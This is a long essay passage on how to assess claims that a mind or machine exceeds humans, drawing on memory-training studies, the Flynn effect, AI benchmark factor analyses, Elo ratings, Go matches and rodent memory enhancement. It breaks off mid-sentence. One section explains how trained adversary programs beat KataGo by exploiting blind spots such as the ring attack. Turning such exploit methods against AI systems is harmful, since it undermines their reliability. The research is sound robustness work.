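*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reported that an undergraduate, S.F., increased his memory span from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. S.F. was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author, who had an average memory and was of average intelligence for a college student. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), a fuller account, reported a span of more than 80 digits after about 250 hours.

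An experimenter read random digits to S.F. at one per second, and he repeated them in order. If he got them all right, the next sequence was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake, it was one digit shorter. He did this for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for over two years. After each session, he tried to recall the digits he had heard in it. At first he could remember virtually nothing, but by the end he could recall more than 90 per cent of them.

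For four days S.F. improved little, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his digit span jumped by four standard deviations. He was a good long-distance runner, and he had begun to remember groups of digits as running times, such as 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added ages for groups that could not be times, so that 893 became 89.3, a very old man. He also added dates, such as 1943 for a year near the end of the Second World War.

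This trick alone would not have taken him to 80 digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, point out that someone who can hold seven items, each a group of four digits, should reach at most 28. S.F. got past that by arranging his groups in a hierarchy, with clusters of groups inside larger clusters. Another subject invented a good code based on dates and times of day but never developed a hierarchy, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits.

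To test whether the running times mattered, Chase and Ericsson gave S.F. sequences that he could not turn into running times. His average span fell by 20 per cent, and on the first run of each session's test, before he had found ways to adapt, it fell almost to where it had started. A few days later they gave him sequences made up entirely of possible running times, and his span rose by 27 per cent, from 15.3 to 19.5.

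After S.F. had practiced with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson switched him to consonants. His digit span had at least doubled by then, but he could repeat about six consonants, which is an ordinary span, and they found no transfer from his practice with digits. The test came well before his peak, so it doesn't exclude some transfer later, but their 1980 account still describes his consonant span as normal, at about seven.

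The gain did extend to other tasks with digits. On a test of memorising a table of 50 digits, S.F. eventually did substantially better than two famous memory experts with lifelong experience. The researchers also taught his method to another runner, who after about 75 hours was ahead of where S.F. had been at the same point. However, the method did not enlarge S.F.'s short-term memory. The groups he coded never had more than five digits, and the final group, which he simply repeated to himself, never had more than six.

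S.F. increased his score more than tenfold, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to its breadth. A good trick would be expected to produce a very large gain on one task and none on a closely related one. On the illustrative numbers, a failure to improve on an untrained task has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth, which would lower the probability from the 1.5 per cent left by the first result to under 0.2 per cent. S.F. also shows how little it takes to reach an extreme score on one dimension, which is all that the loosest definition of superintelligence requires of a machine.

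### Training that aims at the capacity itself

S.F. was one person using a method that suited digits. Commercial and experimental training programmes exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, in the hope of also improving reasoning, reading and arithmetic. There is some reason for this hope, since people who do well on demanding working-memory tasks also tend to do well on tests of reasoning. But that is a difference between people, and it doesn't establish that training one person's working memory would improve their reasoning.

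Researchers call improvement on tasks similar to the trained ones *near transfer*, and improvement on dissimilar tasks *far transfer*. Melby-Lervåg and Hulme (2013), in *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, combined 23 studies containing 30 comparisons between a trained group and a control group. They expressed each effect in standard deviations. Immediately after training, the advantage of the trained groups was:

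| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Verbal working memory | 0.79 |
| Visual and spatial working memory | 0.52 |
| Attention (the Stroop test) | 0.32 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.19 |
| Verbal ability | 0.13 |
| Word reading | 0.13 |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 |

On an IQ-type scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the training would raise verbal working memory scores by about 12 points and nonverbal reasoning scores by about 3. The benefit shrinks as the test becomes less like the training.

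*Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Au et al., 2015) combined 20 studies of training on the n-back task, in which people say whether each item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. It found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations on tests of reasoning, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. Even a gain this small would be worth having if it were real, and Au and colleagues thought it probably was.

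The disagreement is largely about control groups. Some studies compare trained people with people who do nothing between the two tests. The trained people may try harder on the second test because they expect to have improved, which would raise scores on tasks that have nothing else in common. This is the shared cause from the worked example. In a larger review of 145 comparisons, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) found no convincing evidence of far transfer in studies that gave the control group an alternative activity.

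Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme also ran a more direct test in their 2016 review. If training improves reasoning by increasing working memory, studies that produce larger gains in working memory should also produce larger gains in reasoning. They found no such relation. This is stronger evidence against a general effect than a small average gain in reasoning would be, because a small average could mean that the training was too short. A longer or quite different programme might improve reasoning, but a gain on the trained tasks would be weak evidence that it had.

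### A century of rising IQ scores

The Flynn effect is a much larger example. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, according to the discussion guide in *SRG 4*, although the rise may be ending. James Flynn, the political scientist it is named after, was reluctant to treat the higher scores as an equal rise in intelligence. A gain of 30 points over a century would mean that the average person in 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Flynn found this hard to believe of people who ran farms, businesses and governments.

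The improvement was also very uneven. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn reported that between 1947 and 2002 American children gained about 24 points on a test of similarities, with questions such as what a dog and a rabbit have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic. He thought people had become used to classifying things in abstract terms, so that "both are mammals" came more naturally than "you use a dog to hunt a rabbit". Such a change in habits of thought helps with some tasks but makes little difference to others.

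If the gain were entirely in general ability, the tests most closely related to the common factor should have improved the most. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn Effect on g?*, found a correlation of −0.38 between how closely a test was related to that factor and how much its scores rose, so if anything the more closely related tests improved less. Using another method, Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that changes in the underlying abilities could not fully account for the rise in scores, so part of the rise was specific to particular tests.

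Neither finding shows that general ability stayed the same. In the model above, the score on each test rises by $\lambda\,\Delta g$ plus an amount specific to that test. If the specific amounts were largest for tests that depend little on *g*, the correlation would be negative even though $\Delta g$ was positive. There is also some evidence that general ability rose. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) found that scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, which psychologists usually regard as good measures of general ability, rose by about 4 points per decade, twice as fast as scores on tests of acquired knowledge.

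Whether a rise in IQ scores reflects a general gain depends on its causes, and there may be several. One participant in *SRG 4* suggested that the main cause was better nutrition early in the century, smaller families in the middle and falling exposure to lead towards the end. The participant roughly calculated that lower lead levels raised American teenagers' IQ scores by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and early 1990s. Lead damages the developing brain, so removing it could plausibly help with many tasks, while growing familiarity with puzzles would help mainly with puzzles. The gain may therefore have been more general in some decades than in others. A rise in average scores doesn't show which of these causes produced it, even when millions of people have taken the tests.

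### Common factors across AI models

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and this correlation is stronger than the one between human test scores. A high score on one benchmark might therefore be evidence of broad ability.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data included 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much effort it puts into an answer. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tool use, and the others include tests of academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions. Among the 96 configurations with a score on all 12, scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average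 correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variation.

Zhu also predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. The simple average of those eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the missing score. Using three factors, which allows for different kinds of ability, raised this only to 81 per cent. Broad results are therefore a good guide to comparisons *between* models on an unseen benchmark, and combined capability scores rely on this.

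Other researchers report similar figures from different collections. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 language models and 10 benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest factor accounts for almost 70 per cent, and up to two more are worth keeping. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier studies that found different numbers of factors. One found one general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, while the other found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

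Much of this common factor may be progress over time. Newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which makes all the benchmarks correlate. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the data are also compatible with no reduction.

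Krakauer made a similar adjustment with older data, on 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks. For those, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation before the adjustment and 77 per cent after it. In both studies, therefore, a common factor remains after the adjustment, and a model that scores higher than others of its date on one benchmark tends to score higher on the rest.

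Krakauer argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. But the 64 per cent figure comes from four models, far too few for a reliable correlation. Models from the same period are also closer together in overall ability, which usually makes correlations smaller.

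After removing the common factor, Krakauer finds that the leftover scores on different benchmarks are mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average, and sees signs of trade-offs between reasoning and routine execution. The average is weak evidence of such trade-offs. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. If their spreads are similar, this alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of individual pairs may still mean something. For example, leftover scores on school arithmetic and programming tend to rise together, as do those on competition mathematics and advanced science questions.

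### Why a factor across models may not apply to one model

Features can improve together without one improvement causing the others, as they have in mobile phones. Newer phones have had better cameras, longer battery life and sharper screens, so these features correlate across phone models, and a statistician could extract a general factor of phone quality. But putting a better battery into one phone does nothing for its camera. The features improved together because manufacturers worked on all of them between releases.

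AI developers do much the same. Between releases they change the data, computing power, training methods and tools, often all at once. Krakauer adds that models are not independent of one another in the way people in a psychological study are. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train many of them on overlapping text, and work to raise their scores on benchmarks they know. The common factor describes what this whole process has tended to produce. It doesn't directly show the effect of a single change, such as connecting a calculator or training a model on one more kind of problem.

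This is also why matching human performance in one field is weak evidence of ability in others. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, treat parity with humans in coding or translation as evidence of specialised competence under well-defined conditions. They mention that search engines have long recalled more facts than any person, yet nobody calls them generally intelligent. They also draw on François Chollet's argument that if developers produce skill at a task by training a system on enough data, that skill is little evidence of how well the system would cope with something new.

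To find out what a particular change does to a model, researchers have to make that change and test the model on tasks outside the training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 models whose developers had trained them further in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried the gain over to other fields. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Both methods made the copies better at mathematics, but tests in other fields showed different effects. Copies that learned by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers, also tended to improve in those fields, while copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at tasks they could do before.

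## Measuring performance above the best humans

Testing a system on tasks it wasn't trained on shows how far a gain spreads, but not how far above people the gain puts the system. Most tests are poor at measuring this because they are designed to rank people against one another. Someone who writes an intelligence test tries out questions on a sample of the public and keeps those that some people get right and others get wrong. A question that nobody in the sample can answer doesn't help rank them, so the writer drops it. The finished test therefore can't measure ability more than a little above that of the cleverest people in the sample.

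IQ scores also have an upper limit, because a score expresses how rare a performance is among people. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more, three standard deviations above the average. A score of 200 would be 6.7 standard deviations above it, or roughly one person in 77 billion. The world has fewer than 10 billion people, so giving a machine an IQ of 200 compares it with a larger population than exists.

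### Ceilings

The *ceiling* of a test is the highest score it allows. If the best people score 95 per cent, no system can beat them by more than 5 points. A system that can barely answer the hardest question scores 100 per cent, and so does one that could answer much harder questions.

Counting errors instead of correct answers helps a little. People who score 95 per cent make 5 errors in 100 questions, and a system that scores 99.5 per cent makes 1 in 200, which is a tenth as many. But even a rough estimate of the system's error rate requires about ten errors, and so about 2,000 questions. The answer key also has to be more reliable than the system. If 2 per cent of the key is wrong, a system that is always right scores 98 per cent, and its largest possible lead shrinks from 5 points to 3. A system that scored 100 per cent would have reproduced the key's mistakes, which would suggest that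 it had seen the key in training.

Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, and a better scoring method can't remove that limit. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful ten-year-old.

### Contests and ratings

In a head-to-head contest the opponent sets the difficulty, and nobody needs an answer key. Chess players measure strength with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

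$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

- $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of players A and B.
- $E_A$ is A's expected score per game, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

When two players have equal ratings, the power of ten is 1 and the expected score is 0.5. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, so the leader's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the exponent is −2 and the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.01, or 0.99.

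| Lead in Elo points | Expected score per game | Points dropped in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 240 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1 |

The Elo scale has no top, but large leads are hard to measure because the stronger player rarely loses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) mentions that the Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. A program with an 86 per cent chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about one time in twenty. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the result therefore shows a lead of at least about 315 points. A hundred straight wins would raise that minimum only to about 600.

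Testers can measure larger gaps by using a ladder of opponents. If program A scores 0.91 against program B, and B scores 0.91 against the world champion, the formula puts A 800 points above the champion even if they have never played. Engine developers mostly measure progress by playing programs against each other. The release notes for Stockfish 18, the 2026 version of the chess engine, report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.57. The developers also say that the engine is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. There is little reason to doubt this, but its exact lead over the best human is inferred from the ladder, and each rung adds some error. The ladder also depends on strength being a single quantity, so that anyone who beats B will also beat the players B beats, and this turned out to be false in Go.

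### Handicaps, time and cost

Another measure of a margin is how much help the weaker side needs to make the contest even. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest Go program, and won 2–1. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of two stones at roughly 18 points on a board with 361 intersections.

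International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin had said beforehand that nobody can currently beat AI in an even game. His result is compatible with that. A player who gains a fraction of a point on most moves is almost certain to be ahead after 200 moves, so a modest difference in the quality of play can produce a nearly perfect record of wins, and win rates alone can make the difference look larger than it is.

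But three games is a small sample. A player with only a 30 per cent chance in each game would win such a series about one time in five, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones. The time limits were also unequal. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during Shin's turns. With more time, KataGo might have been harder to beat.

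Testers can also compare the time or resources each side needs to reach a result of the same quality. If experts need 100 hours and a system needs one, the margin is a hundredfold, and the test puts no upper limit on it. For a Go program, the resource is search, measured by the number of positions it examines before each move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the level at which a late-2023 version of KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 positions per move. In the match against Shin, KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If those counts are comparable, it had about 400 times the search it needed to match the best people, yet Shin won two of the three games with a two-stone head start. The search ratio and the two-stone handicap are both fair descriptions of the margin, but they give very different impressions of its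 size.

In protein-structure prediction, AI's lead over human scientists is almost entirely in time and cost. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, entrants in a regular contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of about 92 out of 100 on the main accuracy score, where roughly 90 is competitive with laboratory work. Because the score measures agreement with the laboratory result, it can't show much more than that the predictions match laboratory work. AlphaFold was much faster than laboratory work, and by 2022 a public database held its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

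AlphaFold is compared with laboratory work, because nobody can work out a complicated protein's shape by thinking about it. Its lead is huge, but it can't plan the experiment that would follow from its prediction or write the grant application. Stockfish and KataGo have similarly large leads in one game each. All three can do almost nothing on any reasonable list of human mental work, so the size of a lead is as poor a guide to breadth here as it was with S.F.'s digit span.

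### Records and unsolved problems

Some tasks, such as memorising as many digits as possible or finding the shortest route through a thousand cities, have no maximum score, or none that anyone knows. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by trial and selection, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of its kind, known since 1969, needed 49. The improvement was only 2 per cent, but people had failed to find it for 56 years. On tasks like this, the size of an improvement can be a poor measure of how hard it was to achieve.

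A problem that experts have tried and failed to solve sets a bar just above what they have achieved so far. Genewein and colleagues mention several recent AI results of this kind, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. The conjecture proof and many of the manuscripts are written for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

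When a system solves an open math problem, the strength of the evidence depends on how hard people had already tried to solve it. Hundreds of mathematicians may have failed to solve a famous problem over a century, while a capable graduate student might have solved an obscure one in a month if anyone had suggested it. Even solving a famous problem shows only that the system has gone beyond what people have done, since they might have solved it with ten more years of work or with a better idea early on.

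### Whether people could recognise an answer far beyond them

If a system were far more intelligent than any human, people might be unable to tell its best answers from nonsense, just as a dog can't tell good algebra from bad. A test that relies on people to judge the answers would then fail when the system's abilities were furthest above ours.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon without knowing how Cole found them. Many other problems have solutions that are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, although nobody has proved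 it.

People can also judge performance by its results. A spectator who couldn't have found Stockfish's moves can still see that its opponent is in checkmate. Similarly, patients don't need to understand a drug for a trial to show that more of them recovered with it than without it.

This reply applies to much of mathematics, programming, engineering and medicine. It works less well for legal strategy, philosophy or advice on how to run a country, where results take years to appear and have many causes. Judges of such work may reward whatever sounds most persuasive. So the objection holds for some of the domains that Bostrom's definition includes. A tester could still ask the system for predictions and wait to see whether they come true, but judging a constitution this way might take fifty years.

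### How KataGo lost to a weaker player

Wang and colleagues trained programs, called *adversaries*, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see its move, but had no access to the network's internal settings. It started from random play and learned from its own moves in games against KataGo.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It steered games into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Because a sceptic could dismiss these wins as a quirk of the rules, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary.

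The second adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human. It still won 72 per cent of games against KataGo without the ban on early passing when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

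The adversary is not good at Go. *Human games*, a page from the same project, reports that a novice on the team beat it convincingly. It adds that the adversary had a poor model of its human opponent, which may have made the game easier. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 1,007 wins in 1,052 games give it a lead of about 540 points over KataGo. The ratings would therefore put KataGo far above the best professionals, the adversary above KataGo, and a novice above the adversary. No set of ratings can describe these results, because strength in these games is not a single quantity.

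Strong human players can learn the ring attack and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help during the game. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

To fix the problem, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions in December 2022. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. One won 56 per cent of its games against a May 2024 version that examined 65,536 positions per move. Another won 91 per cent of its games against a December 2023 version that examined 512 positions per move. It did so by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, a tactic unrelated to rings.

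Tseng and colleagues also tested two other defences. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The final version beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 positions per move. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. People find the new rings much like the old ones and about as easy to defend against.

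The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes a claim that seems too strong if "superhuman" refers to ordinary games, where professionals lose to the programs, but is fair if the word means that no human can reliably win. A report of a program's margin over humans should therefore include separate results against ordinary opponents and against opponents who are looking for weaknesses. Ordinary games rarely reveal those weaknesses. If a fatal position came up in one ordinary game in 10,000, a tester who watched 1,000 games would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

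These experiments tested no version of KataGo later than May 2024, so they don't show whether the 2026 version has the same weaknesses. Shin's wins in July 2026 seem to have come from ordinary strong play. In the second game, he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error, and in the third, he concentrated on territory.

### The chimpanzee who had practised

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at a memory task. Five different numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed one time in 120.

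When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students both got about 80 per cent right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eye to move around the screen, the students fell to 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed at nearly 80, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans. Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

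The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had much more practice than the students, though both species used the same apparatus and procedure. He had been learning the order of the numerals since he was four and had practised an easier, self-paced version of the task. On the timed test, each chimpanzee had ten sessions of 50 trials, while each of the nine students had one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins describes a further study in which Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students to outperform Ayumu.

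Four practised people are a small sample, but enough to refute the claim that adult humans can't do what Ayumu did. If exceeding humans on one dimension were enough for superintelligence, Ayumu would have looked like a candidate for about two years. Collins also mentions a 2022 review that puts chimpanzees' working memory at around two items, similar to that of a four- or five-year-old child, and questions whether the numeral task measures working memory at all.

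Equal practice is a sensible condition when comparing a chimpanzee with a student, but it is impossible when comparing a person with a machine. Wang and colleagues put KataGo's training at more than 15,000 days on a single graphics chip, or about 41 years. A fair baseline for a claim of superhuman performance is therefore people who have practised until they stop improving. If the claim is about learning ability, the score has to include the amount of practice, and KataGo looks much less impressive on that measure.

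Skilled people also get better over the years. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on Shin's match, thought that without a decade of training with AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone start. Results from 2016 and 2026 therefore have different human baselines, even if both use "the best player in the world" as the comparison.

### What a convincing test needs

1. The testers fix the range of tasks in advance and draw tasks from it at random. If a system beats experts on 30 tasks out of 100 and its developer chooses ten to demonstrate, the developer can show ten successes out of ten. The number of tasks matters too. To support the claim that a system wins on at least 95 per cent of the range, by the usual statistical standard, it would have to win on 59 randomly drawn tasks without a single failure.

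2. The system has not trained on the tasks. Otherwise, a high score may come from remembered answers or a trick like S.F.'s running times. CASP deals with this well by using protein shapes that nobody has published.

3. The tasks have no ceiling within the system's reach. Testers can use contests, records, or time and cost at a fixed quality. If they have to use a test with a maximum score, a perfect result shows only that the system's ability is somewhere above the hardest question.

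4. Both sides have the same tools and time, or the testers state the difference and have a reason for it. A mathematician without a computer is a poor comparison for a system that can run programs. The unequal time limits in Shin's match were acceptable because everyone knew about them, but they make it hard to say how many stones KataGo's full strength is worth.

5. The baseline is practised experts who are trying hard. Shin spent months studying KataGo and had a bonus of 50 million won for each win, as well as a car for winning two games. A volunteer who answers questions for a small hourly fee has less reason to persist with a difficult one, and an average of such volunteers may be far below what people can do.

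6. People who could not have produced the answers can still check them. Without this, the judges may be measuring how convincing the system is. There is a cost, because this condition favours mathematics, programming and games, where developers can also train a system automatically by rewarding correct answers. A test limited to these tasks will probably overstate the system's breadth, so the testers should say which parts of the range they left out.

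7. The testers assign credit to the right part of a combined system. They can do this by testing the person alone, the device alone and the two together. If a person scores 60, a device 90 and the pair 91, the person has added 1 point. Training makes this harder. A strong player who beats KataGo with the ring attack does so without a computer, but the idea came from a program that had played an enormous number of games.

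8. Independent testers repeat the result, and some of them try to make the system fail. Developers can choose which runs to publish, and they may have no reason to look for an opponent as odd as the one that beat KataGo. It took other researchers to find that weakness, and other researchers to give people the practice that Ayumu had already had.

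## Rats with enhanced memory and rats with implants

Researchers who improve memory in rats usually want to understand how memory works or to repair it in patients. They have little reason to compare their animals with people, so it would be unfair to fault their experiments for not showing superintelligence. The experiments can still show how far a gain extends to other tasks, because some of the animals took several different tests. A rat with an extra gene still solves a maze with its own brain, but if a rat follows signals from a computer, the computer may deserve most of the credit.

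### Mice and rats with an extra gene

When two connected brain cells are active at the same time, the connection between them tends to become stronger, and this is probably how the brain stores many of its memories. The NMDA receptor, a channel on the surface of the receiving cell, detects this overlap because it opens only if the sending cell releases its chemical signal while the receiving cell is already active. Some of these receptors contain a component called NR2B, which keeps the channel open for longer and leaves more time for the two events to coincide. The brain makes a lot of NR2B early in life and less in adulthood.

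In 1999, Joe Tsien's laboratory at Princeton University produced mice, known as Doogie mice, that made extra NR2B in the forebrain as adults. Scientific American's *Making Smart Mice* reports that in one test, the mice spent five minutes with two objects, and several days later the researchers replaced one. The Doogie mice concentrated on the new object, while ordinary mice divided their time evenly, as if they remembered neither. In another test, the mice received mild shocks in a chamber. The Doogie mice showed more fear than ordinary mice when researchers returned them to the chamber one hour, one day and ten days later.

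Tsien's team concluded that it should be possible to enhance intelligence as well as memory in mammals. The neuroscientist Steven Rose called this "vulgar hype", according to Progress Educational Trust's *Clever mice*, and argued that human intelligence develops through a child's dealings with other people and the natural world. A molecule could still affect how much a child learns from those dealings. But Rose was right to object to the word "intelligence", because the tests measured learning and memory.

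Ten years later, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, reported the same kind of enhancement in rats. They first compared slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories, from rats carrying the extra gene and from littermates that lacked it. A burst of electrical stimulation raised the strength of a connection to 209 per cent of its starting value in the altered rats and 166 per cent in the ordinary ones. A drug that blocks NR2B reduced these figures to 148 and 139 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra NR2B therefore very likely caused the stronger connections.

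The rats then took three memory tests:

- **Object recognition.** Both groups recognised a familiar object equally well after an hour. The altered rats did better after one day and after three days, and after a week they no longer showed any preference for the new object.
- **A water maze.** The rats had to find a platform hidden just below the surface of cloudy water, using landmarks around the pool. The altered rats found it faster in the second and third daily sessions. After the third session, both groups searched the right area when all the landmarks were present, but the altered rats did better when some were missing. After the fifth session there was no difference.
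- **A T-shaped maze.** The rats had to choose the arm they had not just visited. Both groups learned this equally quickly with a 15-second delay. The altered rats did better with a delay of three minutes, but not reliably with five.

The altered rats' advantage with objects converts to about 0.9 standard deviations after one day and 1.9 after three days. Their advantage in the T-maze at three minutes converts to about 1.3. These conversions assume that the two groups were about the same size in each comparison, which involved between 21 and 28 rats. The advantages are large, but they come from the conditions where the altered rats won. If each delay and each set of landmarks is counted separately, the altered rats were reliably ahead in four of the 11 memory comparisons after training.

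A gene that speeds up early learning or slows forgetting would produce this pattern. Ordinary rats do well enough on the easy versions to leave little room for improvement, and the hardest versions are too difficult for both groups. All the altered rats came from a single genetic line, so the results might instead be due to the inserted gene disrupting something near where it landed. Similar results in mice make that explanation unlikely.

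*Genetic Overexpression of NR2B Subunit Enhances Social Recognition Memory* lists the kinds of memory in which the mice had already outperformed their littermates: recognition, avoidance, fear, spatial memory and spatial working memory. It adds social recognition, the ability to remember another animal. No other enhancement in this section improved performance on so many different tests. Nobody designed the gene for a particular test, so each success is more informative than another success on a trained task would be.

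But every test on the list depends on memory. Success on all of them is good evidence of a better memory, but it can't show whether the mice were also better at solving problems. Testing that would require a task in which everything the animals need is in front of them, such as working out how to open an unfamiliar latch.

Laboratory animals often live in rather bare cages, so the baseline also matters. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* describes experiments that gave mice more stimulating surroundings. This enrichment did not improve the NR2B mice's performance on tests of fear learning, which suggests that the gene had already provided the benefit that ordinary mice get from enrichment. Some of the gene's advantage on those tests may therefore be an advantage only over mice kept in bare cages. In object recognition, enrichment added to the gene's effect.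 Enriched NR2B mice remembered for up to a week, compared with up to three days for other NR2B mice.

Strengthening connections is also not enough to improve memory. The brain has to weaken irrelevant ones too, and it did so normally in both the NR2B mice and the NR2B rats. Mice with some other altered versions of the receptor lost part of that ability, and *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* reports that their memory got worse, even when strengthening had increased. Most genetic changes that researchers have tried in mice impair brain function, though according to *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (2014), a remarkable number improve memory. The NR2B animals are a success, but researchers in the field have tried a great many alterations.

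### The hippocampal implant, step by step

The rat implant that Bostrom mentions works on the living hippocampus, where cells in an area called CA3 send signals to cells in an area called CA1. This link helps turn an experience into a memory. Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) built a device that could stand in for the link, described in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*. The device receives its input from the brain and delivers its output there, unlike a hearing implant, which starts from sound.

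The rats did the two-lever task described earlier, in which they press one lever, wait, and then have to press the other. The experiment had four steps:

1. Electrodes recorded the firing of cells in CA3 and CA1 while each rat did the task.
2. A computer used these recordings to work out how activity in CA3 predicts activity in CA1.
3. The researchers used a drug to block the natural signals, so that the rat had trouble remembering which lever it had pressed.
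4. The device read the activity in CA3, predicted what CA1 would normally have done, and stimulated CA1 with electrical pulses in that pattern.

The prediction in step 2 treats each CA1 cell as something that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In a simplified notation:

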